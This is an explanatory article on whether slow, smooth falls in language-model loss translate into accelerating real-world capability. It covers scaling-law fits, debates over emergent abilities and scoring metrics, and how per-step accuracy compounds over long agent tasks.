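# Does a slow fall in language-model loss produce accelerating real-world capability?

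## How loss falls as compute grows, and what "accelerating" can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train a model on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually follow. They build chatbots and AI agents on models trained this way. The models' prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, but each further fall takes far more computing power than the one before. Some researchers conclude that more computing power now brings little benefit, while others hold that small gains in prediction can bring large gains in useful ability.

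### Loss and compute

Loss is a model's average prediction error over a large body of text. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. A loss of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, because e^3 is about 20. A loss of 1.5 is equivalent to choosing among four or five.

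Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to correct the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations. The researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results. In this formula, loss is proportional to C^-0.05 when each model has enough data and the best size for its compute budget.

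Ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, since 10^-0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute (1/0.05 = 20), or a little more than a million times as much. Six successive tenfold increases in compute lower a loss of 3 to 2.67, 2.38, 2.12, 1.89, 1.69 and then 1.50.

Each of those drops is 11% smaller than the last. Over two or three steps they look almost equal, so loss plotted against the logarithm of compute looks like a straight line. C^-0.05 equals e^(-0.05 ln C), which is close to 1 - 0.05 ln C as long as 0.05 ln C is small. People therefore call the gains logarithmic, meaning that multiplying compute by the same factor brings roughly the same improvement each time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it.

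### "The Scaling Paradox"

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reads these numbers as evidence of very poor returns on compute. He defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as some fixed power of its size, but in practice those powers rarely exceed 3. Ord also notes that GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each was a perceptible leap, but Ord argues that in most fields people would expect at least a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources.

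By the Kaplan formula, 70 times the compute lowers loss by about 19%. A fall of that size evidently went with a change that ordinary users could notice, which exposes a weakness in using one divided by loss to measure ability. Other measures can rise faster. When loss falls from 3 to 1.5, one divided by loss doubles, but the probability that the model typically gives to the right token more than quadruples, from about 1 in 20 to between 1 in 4 and 1 in 5. The 20th power describes how much compute it takes to lower loss. It also describes how much compute it takes to raise ability only if ability rises in proportion to one divided by loss, and nobody has shown that it does.

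Ord adds that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor but leave the exponent unchanged. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) present some preliminary evidence against this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. When they changed the rule for adapting a network's settings to its size, the exponent for model size was about 0.5 instead of 0.35. However, their networks had only two or four layers, and they leave open whether the effect holds at larger scale.

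None of this means that the scaling laws have failed. The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scaling have always diminished, so this is news only if results have fallen short of the known power law. Ord does not claim that they have. In a later exchange, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he is neutral on whether the laws will continue to hold, but argues that the exponential growth in inputs cannot last.

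### The floor under the loss

Text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She was born in" could end with any of thousands of places, and a model can't learn from training which one the writer had in mind. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have some loss. In the Kaplan formula, loss has no such minimum and approaches zero as compute grows, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before reaching zero.

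Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the lowest achievable loss, which should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of natural text. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data. Together they make up the reducible loss.

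The fitted exponents were 0.34 for model size (α) and 0.28 for data (β). A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a larger model and more text. The best division keeps the two penalties in a constant ratio, and both then fall in proportion to compute raised to the power -αβ/(α+β), which is -(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about -0.15. Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. This is far below the earlier figure of a million because reducible loss excludes the part that no model could remove.

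Later work on the same data lowers the figure further. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published exponents made the mismatch worse. Their refit gives exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, so halving reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. Raising both exponents by one standard error changes this to about 40 times, and lowering both changes it to about 60. Barkeshli and colleagues got nearly the same values with the same formula, but a somewhat lower compute exponent when they fitted the curve with a small neural network instead of a formula.

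| Fit | What is halved | Exponent of compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss, no floor | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible loss | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible loss | 0.178 | about 49 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, neural-network fit | reducible loss | 0.16 | about 76 times |

A constant floor also makes a loss curve bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, even when the reducible part of the loss follows a perfect power law. Ord instead takes the bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve to mean that returns are even worse than a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor nearly halves the fitted exponent for Pythia, a family of public models.

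Returns are still poor if the floor is taken into account. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their predictions, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula puts its loss at about 1.92, of which 1.69 is floor and 0.23 is reducible. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that each further halving of the remaining error would take a million times the compute. If the floor is real, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, and 90 times the compute would halve the reducible part but lower the total by only 6%. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at very large budgets the formula's predicted loss approaches the floor, E, and every way of dividing the budget between model size and training data becomes equally effective.

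It is hard to know how much of today's loss is reducible, because researchers can't observe the floor directly and have to infer it from the shape of the curve. The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which shrinks Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.23 to 0.16. The standard error on the new floor is 0.03, about a fifth of that remaining reducible loss. *Skaling* (2026), which tests several scaling formulas on one large collection of training runs, found that the Hoffmann formula's errors were three to four times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, warns that choices about the form of the curve and the fitting method can change the conclusions significantly. Halving reducible loss takes roughly tens of times the compute, but these uncertainties make a more precise figure unreliable.

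### What the optimists need to be true

The opposing view is that value may depend on loss in a strongly non-linear way, so that a slight fall in loss brings a large gain in what a model can do. Its supporters point to emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, and to how small gains in accuracy at each step compound over a long task.

If halving reducible loss takes 49 to 90 times the compute, as calculated above, each halving must multiply usefulness by more than that factor for an extra unit of compute to add more usefulness than the previous one. If each halving made a model ten times as useful, that would be a large gain from a small change in loss, but returns to compute would still diminish.

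Altman's version, if true, does mean that returns to compute eventually increase. *Three Observations* holds that intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources and that its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence. If value grew only exponentially, as e^(kI), and intelligence I were ln C, where C is compute, then value would be C^k, and returns would increase only if k were greater than 1. Faster-than-exponential growth eventually exceeds C^k for every fixed k, including those above 1. Altman gives no measurement to support the claim about value.

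In the Forethought essay, Ord accepts that financial returns might grow faster than compute even while standard measures of quality scale badly. In the 2026 discussion, Ben West raised an OpenAI chart on which compute and revenue both tripled each year, and asked whether value might be growing exponentially along with cost. Ord doubted that the growth in compute had caused the growth in revenue. Tremlett and Ord record the reply that growing revenue more likely pays for the compute, and that ten times the compute in one of those years would not have brought ten times the revenue. The chart cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that compute and revenue would rise together.

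### Three meanings of "accelerating"

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "accelerating". In the strictest sense, capability accelerates if each extra unit of compute adds more ability than the last. Economists call this increasing returns. Loss shows the opposite, because each extra unit lowers it by less than the last. Increasing returns are easy to confuse with a larger gain from each successive *doubling* of compute. If ability grew as the square root of compute, each doubling would add more ability than the one before, but each extra unit would add less.

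People also use "accelerating" to mean exponential growth over calendar time, that is, growth by the same percentage every year. This can happen despite diminishing returns to compute if compute itself grows fast enough. In the square-root example, ability would double each year if compute grew fourfold each year. In early 2025 Ord cited estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better methods were cutting the compute needed by a factor of three a year, which together increase effective compute twelvefold a year. At that rate, reducible loss would similarly halve about every 22 months under the Hoffmann formula, with each halving requiring far more compute than the last.

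Progress per year alone therefore isn't enough to determine the returns to compute. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. But training methods changed along with the amount of compute, and Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correct answers are harder to verify.

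The most demanding claim about calendar time is that the doubling time is shrinking, which makes growth faster than exponential. The debate over this claim is usually about a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth because the doubling time is constant.

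There is an argument that the doubling time must eventually shrink. An AI that could do intellectual work of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches in a finite time. METR (2026), the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measurements, considers the argument good but says there is little data on how faster-than-exponential growth would unfold. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, so the doubling time has already fallen once, from between seven and eight months to less than four.

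## Whether test scores jump while loss falls smoothly

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but users care about narrower things, such as whether a model can add numbers, pass an exam or write working code. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. On some benchmarks, scores stayed flat as compute increased over a wide range and then rose steeply, even though loss fell smoothly throughout.

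### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call these abilities emergent and argue that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models, which lack them. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose in the same way at about 10^23 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

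Test scores that stayed flat as models grew were a poor guide to what further scaling would bring. The largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later beat chance without a major change in architecture. The scale at which a model beats chance also depends on how developers train it. A smaller version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, despite having fewer parameters and less training compute.

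Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. Among the smaller models, loss on the correct answers fell with scale while scores stayed near chance. They noted that strict scoring can hide steady progress, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

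### How strict scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the scoring rule explains many of the jumps. As loss falls smoothly, the probability p that the model gives to the right token rises smoothly too. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and the scorer gives credit only if all of them are right, which makes the score an all-or-nothing metric. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For an answer of 10 tokens:

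| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero and look incapable, although it gets half of the tokens right. The authors acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the formula roughly reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

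One reply to the point about classification tasks is that multiple-choice tests hide progress in a different way. A model usually gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. With four options, raising the right one's probability from 10% to 24% doesn't change the score, because another option must still be more likely. A slightly larger rise can then turn a wrong answer into a right one.

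Such a jump does not by itself mean that returns to compute are increasing. Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of compute, which squeezes huge increases into a short distance. Suppose the loss on the 10-token answer falls towards zero in proportion to C^-0.15, roughly the exponent calculated earlier for reducible loss. Raising the score from 0.1% to 11% takes about 1,900 times the compute, and going from 11% to 60% takes another 18,000 times. Each doubling of compute adds more to the score than the previous doubling until the score reaches 37%, but each extra unit of compute adds more than the last only while the score is below about 0.05%. Loss on a particular task may fall faster than loss on general text, but even if it halved with every doubling of compute, increasing returns would end at a score of about 14%.

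Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and changes needed to correct the answer, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on strict accuracy, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

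They also examined published results from BIG-Bench. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the cases. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. BIG-Bench also has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few could appear to show jumps by chance.

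A third set of tests used image models, for which the researchers knew of no reported jumps. One group of networks compressed and reconstructed pictures, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers created a jump by counting only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. They created another by giving a network credit only if it classified every handwritten character in a series correctly. These experiments show that a strict metric can produce a jump by itself, but other jumps could have other causes. The researchers claim only that some reported abilities are mirages.

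Strict scoring is also often the right measure of usefulness. If a model gets only the first digit of a ten-digit sum wrong, the token edit distance is only one, but the answer is useless to an accountant. A program with one wrong token may not run. For users who need the whole answer, the model's value rises as steeply as the strict score. A smoother metric makes that rise easier to predict, but no less valuable. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgements of quality have similar thresholds.

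### Thresholds that remain under smooth scoring

Some jumps in test scores remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, then compared them at equal loss instead of equal size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

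The researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option began to improve only at the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, which is consistent with the mirage argument but could also have come simply from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers. Before the threshold, their Brier scores were no better than 0.75 (lower is better), the score of a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). A smooth Brier curve, like the one for LaMDA, is therefore not enough to show that knowledge of the answers grew smoothly.

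The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. The researchers did not rescore the mathematics tests with continuous metrics, and they warn that new thresholds may not appear in larger models. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results are better evidence of a delayed start than of a sudden leap.

Luck in training can also make progress look sudden. Developers usually train one model at each size, but the result depends partly on the random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size and varying only the seed (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026). At many sizes, the runs split into one cluster that could add the longer numbers and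 another that could not. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, although the smallest networks never succeeded. A researcher with one run at each size could easily see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and conclude that the ability appears at a fixed threshold.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous metric based on loss. They then ran a more realistic test on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, because training large models from scratch many times would have been too expensive. They reset part of each model at random and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% (chance level) or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions consistently scored around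 chance or better. This split is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the models near 0% had not learned the answer format.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have observed sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs. The review does not settle which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

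### Forecasting a jump from other benchmarks

Early scaling curves often had only a handful of models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, and a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when it has so few points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled in the curves with existing public models. A scaling law fitted to such models' benchmark scores is called an observational scaling law.

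They began with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

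The last step links these abilities to the score on a target task through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises steeply and then levels off. In a simplified form with one ability, S, the two links are

S = θ log C + ν and score = σ(βS + α),

where σ is the sigmoid, θ and ν are specific to the model family, and β and α are specific to the task. Returns to compute diminish for S, which grows only logarithmically, but the sigmoid can still turn its steady growth into a steep rise in the score.

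In the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. They tried it on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts made directly from compute, even when most of the weaker models did poorly on the task. The researchers also published their formulas in advance and checked them about four months later against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well. Using results from only much weaker models, the method also forecast GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents, which have to take actions over many rounds. It was less accurate on transliterating phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the standard tests covered that skill.

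These forecasts use the stronger model's scores on other benchmarks, which are available only after someone has trained it. They show that a jump on one test usually accompanies steady progress on others. To forecast the jump before training, a developer would also have to assume that the family's straight line continues at higher compute. The method also doesn't account for benchmark questions that may have leaked into the training data.

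Later work tries to improve the statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that another technique, the latent factor model, better separates general ability from the quirks of individual benchmarks, but that it leaves out the effect of scale. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two approaches and adds uncertainty ranges to its predictions.

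### How often scores follow a predictable curve

The successes above come from a small number of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On each of the other 28, scores either got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or made a sudden jump.

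This conflicts with the observational results less than it seems. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. They therefore counted an S-shaped rise as irregular, although the observational method predicts that shape. But no rising S-curve could fit a score that falls or fluctuates as models improve.

The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on Commonsense QA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one group of models but improved steadily in another. The two groups' tests used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data seemed better for a task.

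Some of the irregularity may come from badly tuned experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues studied hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts its parameters. Using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they found no visible scaling law for loss when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to these choices. The experiments measured loss, but the researchers argue that forecasts of task scores have the same tuning problems, along with others.

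They also rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same capabilities, even if nobody can tell in advance what those capabilities will be. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds support by showing that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, all fell on a single curve of task performance against loss. On hard tasks such as GSM8K, however, accuracy was close to chance, so the researchers instead measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. We can't tell from smooth progress on that measure when a model will start getting answers right.

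In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the best score developers could reach with a given amount of training compute, rather than a typical model's score. They used about 7,000 models, most of which had been trained further after learning to predict text. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should score below. This upper limit followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute. The pattern was less regular among models without further training, where those with more compute often scored lower than those with less.

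On a sigmoid of this kind, returns to compute can increase only near the bottom, and only if the curve is steep enough there for the score to grow by a larger factor than compute does. The curve levels off at the top partly because the test caps scores at 100%.

On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also worked for the next generation, with the share of newer models below it within two percentage points of the target. Difficult mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute, mostly at the high end. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some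 of the later models may have used more compute by training on more text, but the higher mathematics scores at the same compute show that better training methods also contributed. The rise in mathematics scores therefore overstates what extra training compute alone would have achieved.

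## How small gains per step add up over long tasks

A model that answers 99% of exam questions correctly has almost no room to improve on the exam, but there are always longer tasks on which it can improve. If a job takes hundreds of steps and one mistake spoils it, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% makes success much more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks therefore make progress look slower than it is.

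### From step accuracy to task length

Step accuracy is the probability that a model gets one step of a longer task right. Suppose that this probability, p, is the same at every step, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. The same formula explained the jumps under strict scoring, but Sinha and colleagues fix the success rate, s, and solve for the length. If p^H = s, then H ln(p) = ln(s), so

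H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When the error rate is small, the task length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step, for example, raises it from 69 steps to 138. The same gain in accuracy also adds more steps when accuracy is already high. A gain of 0.1 percentage points adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% accuracy and almost eight steps at 99%.

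Sinha and colleagues say that task length improves exponentially, but by their own formula it grows hyperbolically with step accuracy. An earlier forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, contains a similar mistake. A commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the chance of finishing a task of fixed length is only a power of step accuracy, although the length of the longest feasible task does grow faster than linearly.

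### What the formula implies about compute

Task length can keep doubling while the gains in step accuracy shrink. To succeed half the time on tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Whether returns to compute diminish depends on how much compute each gain takes, which the formula does not include.

If the error per step falls in proportion to C^-k, where C is compute, the task length a model can manage grows in proportion to C^k. Each extra unit of compute then adds more length than the last only if k is greater than 1. If k is 0.15, roughly the exponent for reducible loss, ten times the compute gives only 1.4 times the length, and doubling the length takes about 100 times the compute. A model that could manage 69 steps would manage 97 with ten times the compute and 138 with a hundred times. The second increase adds about 40 steps instead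 of 28 but takes ten times as much extra compute, so compounding alone doesn't overcome diminishing returns.

Length can still grow exponentially over time if compute does. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rate Ord cited in early 2025, a k of 0.15 would double the length every 22 months. Measured time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. That implies a k of about 0.5 if effective compute grew twelvefold a year throughout and caused all of the improvement, and if the number of steps is proportional to human working time. Time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, which would imply a k of about 0.9 under the same assumptions. Counting only training compute, which grew about fourfold a year, raises these estimates to about 0.9 and 1.7, but also attributes to compute the improvements that came from better methods. These rough inferences from trends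 over time can't establish whether k is above 1.

Step error need not fall at the same rate as loss, so a loss curve doesn't give the answer either. Most of the tokens that count towards loss have no bearing on, for example, whether a model adds two numbers correctly. Developers also train models with rewards for completing tasks and let them reason before answering. Both can reduce step error without a matching fall in loss on general text.

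### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a simple procedure when they need neither knowledge nor a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total without writing out any reasoning.

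The tests covered four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

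Larger models lasted more turns, even where a smaller one was already nearly perfect on the first step. Size must therefore help with something other than storing facts. Sinha and colleagues described the gains from size as non-diminishing. They had at most four model sizes from any one family, so they chose not to fit a scaling law, and their results don't provide a value for k.

Model size doesn't help equally on every long task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 models process a 400-step ledger, counting records, adding pairs of numbers and flagging repeated codes. In preliminary runs, the median step of the first failure rose from about 32 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 173 for the 14-billion one, then fell to about 100 for the 32-billion one. Each size had only ten runs, and most first failures were isolated one-letter slips. The error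 rate for recognising repeated codes, however, was lower at 14 billion and 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-sum task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The models might have handled long inputs badly, or their own earlier mistakes might have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

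Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. The drop was smaller for larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history, and larger size did not help with this effect, which they call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

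Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy in Qwen3's thinking models, which developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Asking models to check their previous totals had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the space available for text. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only on tasks where older information no longer matters.

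The researchers also read records of failed runs on three benchmarks for agents. They estimate that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These estimates depend on their judgement of what counts as a repeated mistake.

Self-conditioning makes real tasks harder than the formula implies, because step accuracy falls along the way. But the formula also assumes that models never repair mistakes, which makes tasks seem harder than they are. Serval tested repair by adding 10 to the record count in the model's own history. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included a reminder of the correct count, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20.

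A single number for step accuracy also hides large differences between parts of a task. The same model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without inserted text, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, while its accuracy on the additions hardly changed.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 calls to simple tools. Each step depended on the one before, and the model had to carry four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. With 99% accuracy per call, it would have succeeded 14% of the time. It got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy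 per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, although some of these were aborted development runs. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the accuracy per call to about 99.2%.

Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. In seven long runs, all of which failed, the model skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, so its errors were not independent. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, found that giving the model each step in isolation improved reliability more than just shortening the context did. Developers can therefore change the feasible length of a task by organising it differently, without changing the model.

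### How many steps reasoning models can take

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not get past six. With reasoning, the range among 2025 models was wide:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
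|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

On these figures, the model that completed the longest task was less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate per step than one whose longest task was 18 times shorter. All four models would score nearly perfectly on an ordinary test of single additions. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show what the best models can do now. A model can also add a list of numbers partly in parallel, so 2,176 additions may not require 2,176 consecutive steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found that reasoning greatly increased the length of task a model could complete.

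### A half-life for AI agents

Real projects rarely divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task by the minutes a skilled person would need for it. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes one-day tasks half of the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

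Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. When he proposed the model, the best agent in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

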